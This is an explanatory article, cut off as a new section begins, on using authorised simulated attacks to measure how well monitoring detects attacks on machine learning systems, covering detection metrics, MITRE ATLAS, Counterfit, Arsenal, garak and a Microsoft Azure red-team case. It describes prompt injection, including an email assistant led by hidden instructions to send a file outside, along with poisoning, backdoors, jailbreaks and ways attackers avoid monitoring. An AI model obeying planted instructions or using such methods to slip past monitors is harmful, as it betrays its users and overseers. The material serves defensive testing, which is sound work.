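# Using simulated attacks to test the detection and monitoring of machine learning systems

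## What an attack simulation tests and how it is scored

An attack simulation is an authorised exercise in which the defenders of a computer system attack it themselves to see how its defences and monitoring respond. Organisations have run such exercises on ordinary computer networks for many years, but machine learning systems are a newer target. These are programs whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. They include image classifiers, spam filters, chatbots and the AI agents that read documents and take actions for a user. In October 2020 Microsoft proposed that security analysts use attack exercises to validate the monitoring of such systems. By May 2026 the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre of the US non-profit MITRE, had helped write guidance for imitating attacks on AI, starting with attacks on organisations' chatbots.

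The attackers in an exercise form the red team and the defenders form the blue team. When the two share results to improve the defence, practitioners call it purple teaming. A seeded attack is one that the organisers launch or plant as part of the exercise. Because they know when and where each seeded attack happened, they can measure the monitoring by counting how many it missed, which is impossible for real attacks that went unnoticed.

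*Strategies to validate your security detections* (Siva Kumar, 2016) gives other reasons why real attacks make poor test material. Known attacks may not involve the component under test, an attack may leave as few as two entries in the relevant logs, and breached companies have no incentive to publish their raw logs. The paper describes three ways to produce more test data. The cheapest is to insert invented attacker activity into stored logs and check whether the detector finds it, though real attackers may behave differently. Running a common attack tool in the live environment produces genuine traces, but the detector may learn to recognise the tool instead of the method behind it. A red team working by hand comes closest to a real attack, but it is expensive and typically runs tests once a quarter, while analysts release new detectors all the time.

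### The parts an attacker can reach

An attack on a machine learning system can start in four places: the training data; the model, meaning the numerical parameters that training produced and the code that runs them; the interface through which users send queries and receive answers; and the surrounding infrastructure of servers, accounts, storage and connected tools. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks partly by which of these the attacker must control. It leaves attacks on the hosting platform to ordinary cybersecurity. A monitoring team must cover those attacks too, because an intruder with a stolen password for the training platform can reach both the data and the model without using any technique specific to machine learning.

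Four classes of attack recur in the literature:

- In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. The alteration is often too slight for a person to notice.
- In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or changes training samples, or tampers with the model's parameters, so the damage is present before the model goes into service. A backdoor, also called a trojan, is hidden behaviour planted this way that appears only when a chosen trigger is present in the input.
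- In model theft, which the NIST taxonomy calls model extraction, the attacker sends queries and uses the answers to work out the model's architecture or parameters.
- In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read, such as an email or a web page, to override what the user asked for. This works because a language model takes in data and instructions through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues call this form indirect, since a third party plants the text and the user is often the victim. Their term for an attack that the user types in is direct prompt injection.

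Different attacks leave traces in different places. Poisoning, if it is visible at all, appears as a change to a dataset, perhaps months before any harm. Model theft may involve thousands of queries that each look innocent on their own, while an evasion attack can be a single query that resembles all the others. A team that watches logins closely but keeps no record of queries could therefore be good at detecting stolen passwords and still have no way to detect model theft. A single overall score for monitoring would hide this difference.

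The result of a simulation also depends on how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture, while a black-box attacker has little more than the interface open to any user. Black-box tests are a more practical way to imitate an outsider, and researchers use white-box tests to see how a system performs in the worst case. A detection rate is hard to interpret unless the organisers state which kind of attacker they used.

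### Whether an attack succeeded and whether anyone noticed

People often confuse whether an attack achieved its goal with whether the defenders noticed it. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that reach the attacker's goal, whether or not anyone notices. The detection rate is the share of all attacks, including failed ones, that the defenders notice. Every seeded attack either succeeds or fails and is either detected or missed, which gives four possible outcomes.

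| | Detected | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | Prevention failed and monitoring worked. The speed of the response now decides how much harm follows. | Prevention and monitoring both failed. Without the exercise, the defenders would not know about the weakness. |
| Blocked | Prevention and monitoring both worked against this attack. The defenders have a warning and can prepare for the next attempt. | Prevention worked and monitoring failed. The attacker can go on trying variations unobserved. |

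An exercise on an ordinary network produced examples of all four. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) attacks organisations' networks at their request, and its report *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (November 2024) describes one such test at a critical infrastructure organisation. At the end of the test, the red team staged 13 events to provoke a response. When the team ran a well-known malicious file on a domain controller, the server that manages an organisation's accounts, protective software recognised and removed it. When the team created new administrator accounts on a workstation and a server, an automatic process stripped them of their administrator rights, but nothing flagged their creation. The team then used a compromised administrator account to run programs on several workstations and domain controllers, and the organisation reported no reaction.

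In the remaining cell, the attack succeeded and was detected. The team first tried to send a gigabyte of mock sensitive data out of the network, but a proxy server probably stopped it. The team tried again in blocks of 100 megabytes, and the data went through. Hours later, the organisation blocked the domain the team was using and cut off its access to the compromised machine. A prompt alarm about the first attempt might have given the defenders time to prevent the second, so a blocked attack that nobody notices still counts against the monitoring. These outcomes rest on the organisation's own account, because the red team could not fully observe the responses and no separate referees assessed them.

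Neither rate can substitute for the other. Suppose a red team launches 100 attacks, of which 40 succeed, and the monitoring flags 80. Crude attacks tend to be easy both to block and to flag, so the 80 might consist of all 60 blocked attacks and only 20 of the successful ones. The monitoring would then have missed half of the attacks that succeeded. A team can calculate this figure only if it records both outcomes for each attack, not just the two totals.

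On some machine learning systems, the two questions partly overlap. If a filter rejects every input it flags, every attack it flags is also blocked. If the filter lets a malicious instruction through but the model behind it does not follow the instruction, the attack belongs in the cell for blocked and missed. Good records can reveal such cases. Vassilev and colleagues note that logging user activity may let operators identify attempted as well as successful direct prompt injections. Organisers can also test detection without testing prevention. During the CISA exercise, they eventually told the defenders to stop blocking the red team and only report what they observed.

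### From record to response

The word "detected" is imprecise. *Introducing the Funnel of Fidelity* (2019), from SpecterOps, a company that helps organisations build detection programmes, divides the work into collection, detection, triage, investigation and remediation. Millions of recorded events are narrowed to hundreds of alerts, then to a few leads that someone examines in depth, and an attack can drop out at any stage.

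For example, a company might have an AI assistant that reads staff email and can open and send files. In a test, the red team emails an employee a message with hidden instructions. The assistant follows them and sends a dummy file to an outside address. Four things have to happen for the defenders to stop this.

The system must first have recorded the event. If it stores only the assistant's final reply to the employee, and not the email the assistant read or the action it took, the defenders have nothing to search. Records of this kind, such as queries, logins, file access and tool calls, are called telemetry. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense judges a source of telemetry by how precise it is, how much volume it generates, how quickly it arrives, how hard it is for attackers to evade, how many versions of an attack it covers and how much context it gives about intent. A July report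 by CISA (2024) on a different exercise found that a federal agency did not effectively collect, retain and analyse its logs. In SpecterOps's experience, however, most organisations collect enough telemetry to get started, and they blame missing telemetry too readily.

Next, something must flag the event. SpecterOps describes how, after red team exercises, a defender commonly hears about an attack, searches the logs and announces, "yea we saw that… here is the event". The event was in the logs, but no rule existed to turn it into an alert. A rule can also exist but be switched off. In CISA's November 2024 exercise, the red team added new accounts to the most powerful administrator group, but the alert for that action was disabled. The organisation switched it on, the team repeated the action, and the alert appeared on the monitoring dashboard.

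A person then has to investigate the alert. SpecterOps describes a client whose software raised an alert about a known method of stealing credentials, but an analyst who did not know the method well enough marked it as a false positive. At the start of the CISA red team's exercise, security software stopped a phishing attack and generated an alert, but no defender read it.

Finally, someone must act on the alert. In the email example, that would mean cutting the assistant's access to outgoing mail, finding out what it sent, and checking whether other staff received the same message. After CISA notified the organisation of the flaw that had let the red team in, the defenders took the affected site off the public internet but left its server running, and a week passed before they declared an incident. SpecterOps argues that an attack counts as detected only if it leads to some kind of remediation.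 Most published detection rates do not meet this demanding standard, because they count only whether an attack was flagged. But the standard fits the purpose of monitoring better, since an alert protects people only if someone acts on it.

Recording how far each seeded attack got makes a poor result useful. In 2022 a CISA red team spent three months inside a large organisation whose security CISA considered mature. According to CISA (2023), the organisation never detected the team, even when the team tried to set off a response. Defenders who score zero know that something is badly wrong, but they still have to find out whether they lack logs, rules, trained analysts or the authority to act, because each has a different remedy.

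### Keeping track of the seeded attacks

All of this depends on the red team's notes. Siva Kumar gives the example of a log entry that amounts to "ran tool X at this time". With so little detail, the blue team may need an inordinate amount of time to find the matching records. A usable entry includes a unique identifier for the attack, its exact start and end times, the account and machine it came from, its target, and whether it reached its goal.

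Imprecise red team notes waste time and can also make the scores wrong. If an alert fires at 14:05 and the red team's activity is logged only as "in the afternoon", the scorer may credit the monitoring with catching an attack when something harmless triggered the alert. Time to detection cannot be calculated without a start time. Some of the suspicious activity during an exercise may also be unrelated to it. In the July 2024 case, CISA and the agency went through events and separated the red team's activity from the rest. Whatever they could not attribute to the red team pointed to unexpected behaviour on the network or possibly to a real intruder. With a vague log, a defender could dismiss a real break-in as part of the test.

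The identifier for a simulated attack belongs in the organisers' records, not in the attack itself. As a quick check that the pipeline works, Siva Kumar suggests labelling old test data with a user name such as "eviluser" and looking for that name at the top of the day's alerts. But if the detector can use the label as a clue, the exercise measures how well it detects the label rather than the attack.

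### Keeping an exercise safe

Even a simulated attack can break a live system. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) warns that experienced testers can reduce this risk but not remove it. In its planning phase, before any testing, the testers agree on rules and goals and obtain documented approval from management. An organisation may forbid particular tools or restrict them to certain hours, and it can have the testers stop before any step that would cause damage. For a machine learning system, sensible limits would also cover the number of queries, the accounts and documents the red team may use, and the real-world actions an AI agent may take during the test.

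An attack simulation has to balance safety against realism. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which governs attack tests on the live systems of certain financial firms, requires secrecy because security staff who know about a test are likely to be more alert than usual. Only a small control team inside the firm knows about the test, and it manages the risks. The active phase should last at least 12 weeks. If the testers get stuck, the control team may give them information or access so that the test can continue, and a fair score has to note where it did so. Afterwards, the testers and defenders replay the attack together and hold a purple teaming exercise.

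In CISA's November 2024 exercise, the red team got in through a weakness so easy to exploit that CISA reported it to the organisation immediately. This was the responsible choice, but it broke the exercise's secrecy. The defenders then went looking and found much of the team's activity on their Linux machines. Because those detections followed a tip-off, they are weak evidence of what the monitoring would have caught unprompted.

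If testers don't clean up fully after an exercise, they can leave a way in for real attackers. In one exercise, the testers got in through a web shell, a small program that lets someone run commands on a web server remotely. An earlier third-party security test had left it there, and the organisation's defenders did not know it existed. Luckily, the next person to use it was another tester. CISA's team took more care in the 2022 exercise. After using an account's extra permissions to take over a workstation, it removed those permissions and restored the original settings.

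Many machine learning systems retrain on data they collect in use, so a simulated attack can contaminate later training. The NIST taxonomy defines poisoning as inserting or modifying training samples, and a red team does this to the model it is testing if its malicious inputs enter the next training set with the wrong labels. Some detectors also learn what normal activity looks like. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) points out that an attacker may teach such a detector to treat attacks as normal, and seeded attacks left in the logs as ordinary traffic could do this by accident. Correctly labelled test attacks are a problem too, because a detector trained on them will score well on them next time without having become any better at catching new ones. The organisers therefore need to use the identifiers to find every seeded item and keep it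 out of training.

### The measures

Four quantities describe how well monitoring performs:

- The detection rate, or recall, is the number of attacks flagged divided by the number of attacks launched.
- The false positive rate is the number of harmless events flagged divided by the number of harmless events.
- Precision is the number of attacks flagged divided by the number of all alerts, true and false. It is the chance that a given alert is real.
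- Time to detection runs from the start of an attack to the moment when the monitoring flags it.

Time to detection can be measured only for attacks that the monitoring caught, so it should be reported alongside the detection rate. An average of four minutes, for example, might cover only three of twenty attacks. The false positive rate can also be misleading, because teams usually treat everything they did not seed as harmless. If the traffic contains a real attack, a correct alert about it will be counted as a false positive.

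Small exercises support less than they seem to. Suppose a team seeds 30 attacks and the monitoring catches all 30. The observed miss rate is zero, but the true one could be higher, and the team may simply have been lucky. If the monitoring misses a share *p* of attacks in the long run, and each attack is an independent trial, the chance of catching 30 in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 9.5%. A miss rate of nearly 10% is thus still compatible with a perfect score at 95% confidence. (This is a one-sided limit. A two-sided 95% interval reaches 11.6%.)

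*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) describes a shortcut surgeons can use for the same calculation. If no complications have occurred, the upper limit on the complication rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of operations. For a team that detects all 30 of its seeded attacks, the shortcut gives an upper limit of 10% on the miss rate. To bring that limit down to 1%, the team would need to detect about 300 attacks without a miss. The attacks must also be separate trials. Thirty small variations on one attack from one tool are closer to a single trial, and however many the team runs, the result doesn't cover kinds of attack it did not try.

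The other calculation concerns false alarms, which can far outnumber real alerts even when the false positive rate is low. For example, a service might receive a million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. If its monitoring has a detection rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%, it flags 99 of the attacks and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests. About 1 in 100 of the day's 10,098 alerts is real.

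The general formula follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for working backwards from evidence to its cause. If *b* is the share of requests that are attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When attacks are rare, *b* is tiny, and the second term of the denominator, which represents harmless traffic, dominates. Axelsson introduced the problem with a medical test that has the same numbers. The test is 99% accurate and the disease affects one person in 10,000, so a patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. Ignoring how rare the condition is is called the base-rate fallacy.

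Better detection hardly helps. If the monitoring caught all 100 attacks, precision would still be about 1%. Only a lower false positive rate makes a real difference:

| False positive rate | False alerts a day | Real alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 99 | 91% |

Even the third row may not be good enough. Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, so he turned to studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. These suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. At that point the analyst starts dismissing real alerts along with false ones, so an attack can be missed even though the detector caught it.

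Precision measured in an exercise does not carry over to daily operation. In a test where half of the events are attacks, monitoring with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate has a precision of 99%. With the same settings, its precision drops to 1% on the service described above. The sound procedure is to measure the detection rate and the false positive rate separately, then put both into the formula with a realistic estimate of how common attacks are. Measuring the false positive rate accurately takes a lot of harmless traffic. If a team replays 1,000 harmless requests and gets no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three, which would mean about 3,000 false alerts a day on a service with a million daily requests.

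## The Adversarial ML Threat Matrix and the tools built on it

On 22 October 2020 Microsoft and MITRE published the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a table of methods for attacking machine learning systems. According to Microsoft, 11 organisations contributed, including IBM, NVIDIA and Bosch. Researchers at the University of Toronto, Cardiff University and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute also advised on it. The matrix was intended for security analysts, who watch an organisation's computers for signs of attack. Microsoft wanted them to learn from the attacks in the matrix, carefully run similar exercises in their own organisations and use the results to check whether their monitoring worked.

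### A familiar format

The matrix copies the form of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of how attackers behave on ordinary computer networks. Each column of ATT&CK is a tactic, an aim that an attacker pursues at some stage, such as getting into the network or stealing data. The entries in a column are techniques, the general methods of achieving that aim. Phishing, for example, is a technique for getting in. A procedure is the exact way a particular attacker carried out a technique, down to the tool and the command.

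Microsoft chose this form because many analysts already used ATT&CK and would not have to learn a new framework. It also suited the attacks Microsoft had seen, in which intruders combined phishing and movement through the network with methods specific to machine learning. Microsoft had found that attackers who steal a model usually do so to prepare an evasion attack. An analyst who knows this can treat a stolen model as a warning that altered inputs may follow.

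Hyrum Anderson, principal architect of Microsoft's Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning group, said in a conference talk a few months later that academic research had given analysts little help with such attacks (Dark Reading, *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models*). Researchers had written more than 2,000 papers about attacks such as altering a picture of a tabby cat until a model misidentifies it, but security staff, busy with phishing, ransomware and leaked passwords, questioned how this research related to their work. Microsoft and MITRE filled the matrix with attacks they had vetted as effective against systems in real use.

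Microsoft also surveyed 28 businesses, and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. The respondents ranged from Fortune 500 companies to governments and non-profits, and the security analysts among them generally saw attacks on machine learning as a future problem. Dark Reading reported that almost 90% of organisations did not know how to secure these systems, which is a stronger claim than the survey supports. Microsoft did not explain how it chose the 28, and even a random sample of that size would only place the true figure between about 72% and 98%. The question covered security tools in general, so the survey did not measure how many of the businesses monitored their models.

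The matrix's *Case Studies Page* lists 11 case studies. In one of them, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post offensive messages within a day of its launch. In another, a researcher registered an account on the misconfigured code repository of Clearview AI, a face recognition company, and found passwords and storage keys there without using any machine learning technique. The page's introduction also states that machine learning systems in production have "little to no logging and alerting attached to their use", but it includes no survey to support this claim. If the claim was right, most of the exercises Microsoft was recommending would have failed at the first step for lack of records.

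### Microsoft's attack on its own service

In one of the case studies, a Microsoft red team set out to disrupt an internal service of Azure, the company's cloud computing business. The service took requests for containers and virtual machines, which are packages of software that share a physical computer with others. A machine learning model decided which computer each one would run on.

Anderson's talk, the *Case Studies Page* and MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the catalogue that the matrix later grew into, all describe the exercise. *ATLAS* divides it into eight steps. None of these accounts lists what the service recorded, but each step shows what a company could have collected.

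The team began by gathering information about the model, which MITRE classes as searching open technical databases. Reading published papers leaves no trace with the target. If the team also used internal documentation, access logs could have shown it, but colleagues read such pages every day, so the team's visits might not have stood out.

The team then logged in with valid credentials it had from the start, on the assumption that a real attacker could get them by phishing or from an employee who reused a password. This saved time, but the exercise could not test whether defenders would catch the theft of the credentials or a phishing email that led to it. The remaining evidence was a successful login with a time, a device and a network address. An alert could have fired if the device was unfamiliar or if the account suddenly began using new services. MITRE notes that legitimate credentials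 make an intruder harder to detect.

Once inside, the team found that anyone could read the model's training data and key parts of the process that collected it. File access records could have shown one account reading a large share of the data, and network records could have shown the data leaving. But the permissions allowed the team to read it, so there were no refused requests to raise suspicion. To spot the problem, the defenders would have needed to know who normally read that data and how much they read.

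The accounts differ on what the team took. According to the *Case Studies Page* and MITRE, the team found the model file, and MITRE adds that it copied out both the model and the data. Anderson said that the team used the data to build "a poor man's replicable model" that probably differed from the real one. The discrepancy matters to anyone who wants to repeat the exercise to test monitoring. Few people need to open a production model's file, so an alert on each download would produce few false positives. Training data can have many legitimate readers, so the same alert would produce many more.

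The team used its substitute model to search offline for combinations of resource requests that would lead the model to overload a computer. This was the most technical part of the attack, and the service's monitoring could not have detected it, because the team sent the service no queries. Anderson said working offline was important because the team did not know what logging, monitoring and auditing the live service had.

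Attackers in at least five of the 11 case studies rehearsed on a copy of the model, but getting the copy sometimes exposed them to detection. To imitate the security company Proofpoint's email filter, researchers sent many emails through the real filter and collected the scores it left in their headers. Proofpoint could have noticed that traffic. In a different Microsoft exercise, on a product that runs AI on customers' own devices, the red team practised on a publicly available version of the model. Monitoring for bursts of probing queries might catch someone copying the email filter, but there would have been no such queries to detect during the offline stage of either Microsoft exercise.

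The team attacked from a different account, requesting the combination of resources it had worked out. In MITRE's version, it first tested its examples on the live system and then replayed them. The service could have logged the account, the resources requested and the model's decision about where to place them, but each request was valid on its own. Because the team had switched accounts, the records would not have linked the attack to the earlier reading of the training data unless they tied both accounts to the same device or address.

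The team then made its virtual machines use as much processing power and memory as possible, which left too little for the other containers on the same computer. Records of the computer's load would have shown this clearly, though the staff on duty might have mistaken it for a capacity problem. A check that compared the model's placements with what each computer could handle would have pointed to the cause. Anderson recommended this kind of check after the exercise.

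None of the accounts of the exercise reports whether an alert fired or a defender noticed anything at any step. MITRE records only that the team accomplished its goals. The exercise is therefore good evidence that an ordinary account could lead to an outage, but it is not evidence about the quality of Microsoft's monitoring. MITRE's case study format makes this omission easy, because each step has fields for the tactic, the technique, a description and the next step, but none for whether anyone detected it.

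### Counterfit and Arsenal

Microsoft released Counterfit, an open-source tool for attacking machine learning models, in 2021. It began as a collection of scripts, each written to attack one model. Microsoft says the tool gives security staff a single set of commands for running published attack algorithms on models that handle text, images or other data. Users can choose an attack and its settings themselves, or have Counterfit scan many models automatically. They can repeat a scan after fixing a weakness to see whether the fix worked.

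Microsoft's red team used Counterfit to replay techniques from the matrix against the company's production AI services. The team was looking for vulnerabilities, so the main result was whether each attack worked. Counterfit also logs the attacks it runs against a model. Microsoft suggested that data scientists and engineers could use this log to understand how their models fail. A blue team could also compare the log with its monitoring alerts to find attacks it missed, for example if 500 altered images were sent between 14:00 and 14:20 and the monitoring raised no alert in that time. Microsoft did not mention this use or publish a detection rate.

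Counterfit tests less than the length of its attack list suggests. Microsoft's *Counterfit* page lists 19 attacks on text models, 13 on models that use tables of data and 50 on image models. But 31 of the 50 image attacks are simple edits such as blurring, cropping, rotating or pasting in an emoji. Monitoring that caught all 31 could still miss an alteration too slight to see. The text attacks mostly change wording to mislead a model, and none is a prompt injection, which is now one of the main concerns for companies that use chatbots.

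In March 2023, MITRE and Microsoft released Arsenal, a plug-in for attacking a whole system instead of a single model. It connects Counterfit to Caldera, MITRE's platform for adversary emulation, which simulates attacks by copying the documented behaviour of real attackers step by step. In Caldera, a user picks an adversary profile, and a program on the test machine carries out its steps. MITRE (2023) said that Arsenal would let security staff emulate attacks on machine learning without a deep background in the subject. Charles Clancy, a senior vice president at MITRE, said that other automated tools were better suited to research on specific weaknesses in a model than to the threats it would face inside a company's network.

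MITRE's *Autonomous Adversary Profiles* page describes three profiles. One searches a computer for files made with TensorFlow, a common machine learning library, runs an image classifier on any pictures it finds and sends out the collected files. The "ML Model Thief" looks for model files of several types, gathers and compresses them, and sends them out. The "ML Model Evader" searches the network for a server that hosts models, gains access to one and uses Counterfit to attack it with altered images.

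These profiles would test different parts of the monitoring. The model thief uses only ordinary file operations, so a company's existing security software might catch it without any checks specific to machine learning. The model evader would leave traces on the network and in the model's query log. Defenders who keep these records in separate places might see a network scan and some odd images without realising they are part of one attack. However, MITRE recommends running the evader in a ready-made practice environment that is deliberately vulnerable. Running it there shows that the attack works and gives analysts something to practise on, but does not show what an organisation's own monitoring would catch.

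Both tools now appear dormant. As of March 2025, the last change to Counterfit's code was in October 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Counterfit's page still listed version 1.1.0 in April 2026, though Microsoft has not marked the project as archived. The newest abilities and profiles on MITRE's *Arsenal* page date from June 2023. Arsenal depends on Counterfit, and users have to add Arsenal to Caldera themselves.

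Much of the newer work concerns language models. NVIDIA's garak is an open-source scanner that sends a language model a series of attack prompts and records each prompt, the model's reply and the verdict of an automatic check on whether the attack worked. Its developers call these checks detectors, but they examine the model's replies and are unrelated to the defenders' alerts. Aracan (2026), in *Red team your AI model with garak*, recommends the tool to developers whose security team has asked whether anyone has tested their new chatbot for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get it to ignore its rules. PyRIT, which Microsoft released in 2024, can carry on longer attack conversations and stores the prompts, replies and scores in a database.

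These records show exactly what the attacker sent, but they give only the attack success rate. To calculate a detection rate, a team would still have to match each prompt to the alerts from its own monitoring.

### From the matrix to ATLAS

Microsoft's *Best practices for AI security risk management* (2021) notes that by December 2021 the matrix had evolved into MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems). The 2026 edition has 16 tactics, 14 of which correspond to tactics in ATT&CK. The other two, gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it (for example, by training a substitute model), are specific to AI. MITRE (2023) describes ATLAS as complementary to ATT&CK, so a team that monitors an AI system needs both.

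The catalogue is growing quickly. In autumn 2025 MITRE's *Updates* (2025) page listed 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. By August 2026 EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, counted 170 techniques and 57 case studies. If the 170 includes sub-techniques, as it probably does, the total rose by about half from 112. Many of the additions concern AI agents. They include stealing passwords from an agent's configuration and sending data out through the agent's tools.

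Some of this material comes from real incidents. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation* (Sundar, 2026), presented in February, analyzes incidents involving OpenClaw, an AI agent that can make decisions and complete tasks without continuous human oversight. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates ATLAS every month and has a faster process for investigating new incidents.

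MITRE also gives each technique a maturity level. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means a red team or similar group has shown it on a realistic system, and "realized" means a real attacker has used it. A team with time for only a few exercises could start with the realized techniques. But the label depends on what people have discovered and reported. If monitoring is as poor as the *Case Studies Page* suggests, real attackers may be using some "feasible" techniques without anyone noticing.

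ATLAS offers less help than ATT&CK with building detection. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS* (2025) reports that MITRE overhauled the defensive side of ATT&CK in October 2025, adding structured detection strategies. The ATLAS entry for acquiring public AI models, for instance, has a description, a maturity level and a list of the kinds of AI it concerns, but no field for detection, so a blue team has to work out which records would reveal the technique. The division between the catalogues is also shifting, as the October 2026 version of ATT&CK added AI-focused techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) page.

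The newest work returns to Microsoft's original aim of having analysts run exercises. In May 2026 Cunningham and Dotter described guidance, best practices and playbook structures for emulating attacks on AI systems. A playbook sets out an attack so that different teams can run it the same way. The initial scenarios include prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. The supporting code uses Ansible, a tool that sets up and runs software from scripts, and users can choose which language model to attack. At the time, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense still planned to release the code publicly and connect it to Caldera through new plug-ins.

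Being able to change the model would also help teams test monitoring. Suppose a company has a filter that reads incoming text and raises an alert when it finds hidden instructions. If the red team sends the same attacks to three different models behind that filter, the detection rate should hardly change, while the attack success rate may change a lot. A team that ran the playbook on only one model might mistake that model's resistance to the attacks for good monitoring. Cunningham and Dotter give no results from running the playbooks, so readers can judge the playbooks' value for measuring detection only from their design.

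### Counting the techniques covered

Defenders can mark each technique in a catalogue for which they have a detection rule and quote the marked share as their coverage. Many do this with ATT&CK. Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024), in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, cite a 2020 survey in which 57% of security professionals used ATT&CK to evaluate their security products. They also found 19 companies that used ATT&CK in advertising. Staff at a firm that assesses cyber risk told them that some customers took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure".

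To see what the percentage means, the researchers collected the detection rules of three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, in October 2022. These products monitor computers for suspicious activity, and their makers label most rules with the ATT&CK techniques the rules are meant to detect. The study compared 2,251 labelled rules with the 191 techniques then in ATT&CK. It also examined 2,195 rules from Sigma, a collection that volunteers contribute to.

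The commercial products covered between 48% and 55% of the techniques, and Sigma covered 79%. A technique counted as covered if it had at least one rule, whatever its quality. Splunk and Elastic give their rules risk scores, which help analysts decide which alerts deserve attention. When the researchers kept only the high-risk rules, coverage fell from 52% to 25% for Splunk and from 48% to 26% for Elastic. Carbon Black publishes severity scores instead, and with only its high-severity rules, its coverage fell from 55% to 46%. Since each company sets its own scores, the smaller fall does not prove that Carbon Black's rules were better.

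None of the three products had a rule for 53 of the techniques. The researchers read MITRE's descriptions of these techniques to find out why, and concluded that most of the gaps were not the products' fault. For 21 techniques, the known detection methods work badly, often because they would produce too many false positives. A company could cover some of these only by adding rules that waste its analysts' time. Another 13 techniques target equipment or services other than the computers that these products watch. Eight take place on somebody else's systems, such as an attacker reading a company's social media pages.

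Even the filled boxes are hard to compare. The researchers identified 37 threats, such as particular pieces of malware or groups of attackers, that at least two of the products had rules for. No two products shared a technique label for 19 of these threats, and the labels matched completely for only one. Some of the disagreement arises because different rules for the same malware may look for different behaviour. But Elastic and Splunk had almost identical rules for suspicious use of a standard Windows network tool, and still labelled it differently. Elastic called it communication with the attacker and Splunk called it theft of data, so the same evidence would have filled different boxes depending on which product a company had bought.

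MITRE staff told the researchers that inconsistent labels may not be a problem, and could even be a good thing. This is reasonable when an analyst uses a label to understand an alert, since an event can serve more than one purpose, but it doesn't make the percentages any more reliable. MITRE also warns against treating ATT&CK as a checklist and against assuming that one way of detecting a technique is enough.

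Virkud and colleagues read the products' rules but did not run attacks. Their results show that coverage poorly describes what the products look for, but not what share of attacks the products would catch. The percentages are also not direct evidence about ATLAS, because they describe rules for ordinary computers in 2022, before most of the current AI techniques had entered the catalogue.

The underlying problems do carry over, and some are worse. In ATLAS, MITRE uses one technique, evading an AI model, for all of the following:

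- the unusual resource requests in Microsoft's Azure exercise
- slightly altered images sent to an image classifier
- a printed pattern that fooled a face identification service
- malware modified to get past an antivirus product
- a man who wore wigs in photographs for forged identity documents

A rule that catches the modified malware would not catch the man in the wigs, yet it would fill the same box. The labels are also debatable. MITRE labelled the final step of the Azure exercise as evasion, but denial of service, a separate technique in ATLAS, would be equally defensible because the exercise aimed to disrupt a service.

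Full coverage of ATLAS is impossible because attackers carry out some techniques where defenders cannot see them, such as reading published research or training a substitute model on a private computer. Coverage can also drop without any change in monitoring, because ATLAS grows so quickly. In autumn 2025 it listed 112 techniques and sub-techniques, so a team with rules for 60 of them could have claimed 54% coverage. By August 2026 it listed 170, and the same rules would give 35%.

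MITRE's *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) suggests a better way to measure ATT&CK coverage, by listing the distinct ways of carrying out each technique, or implementations, and counting how many the rules can detect. For example, an attacker can create a scheduled task on a Windows computer with a command or by editing the registry directly. If a technique has eight known implementations and the rules detect two, the coverage is 2 out of 8 instead of a green box. Feffer also scores how hard each signal is for an attacker to avoid and how well it separates malicious activity from normal activity.

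This would reveal many of the gaps that a technique count misses. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* page summarises two case studies that reached this conclusion, one based on 144 Sigma rules for Windows security logs. However, the software calculates the scores by reading the rules and looking up standard values for the signals they use, so it cannot show whether a real attack would produce an alert that someone acts on.

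Finding that out requires an attack. MITRE has run yearly emulations of real attacker groups against commercial security products since 2018 and publishes whether each product detected each step. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024) draws on those results and also treats techniques as too coarse a unit for measuring coverage. A team testing an AI system could combine the two ideas by seeding several attacks for each implementation and reporting a separate detection rate for each implementation.

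For example, a company might test its chatbot with 90 prompt injections, hiding 30 in emails, 30 in web pages and 30 in shared documents. Suppose the monitoring flags 28 of those in emails, 25 in web pages and none in shared documents. These separate results show that the monitoring works fairly well for emails and web pages and probably does not examine shared documents at all, so the company would know which logs to check first. The overall detection rate of 59% would hide this gap, as would a map of ATLAS techniques, where the box for indirect prompt injection would be green.

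## IBM's simulated attacks on model-training platforms

In 2025 IBM's X-Force Red, a team that companies hire to attack their systems, published two sets of simulated attacks on the platforms where organisations build their models. Both sets included detection advice, so a security team can check which records each attack leaves and whether its own systems keep them.

### What a training platform holds

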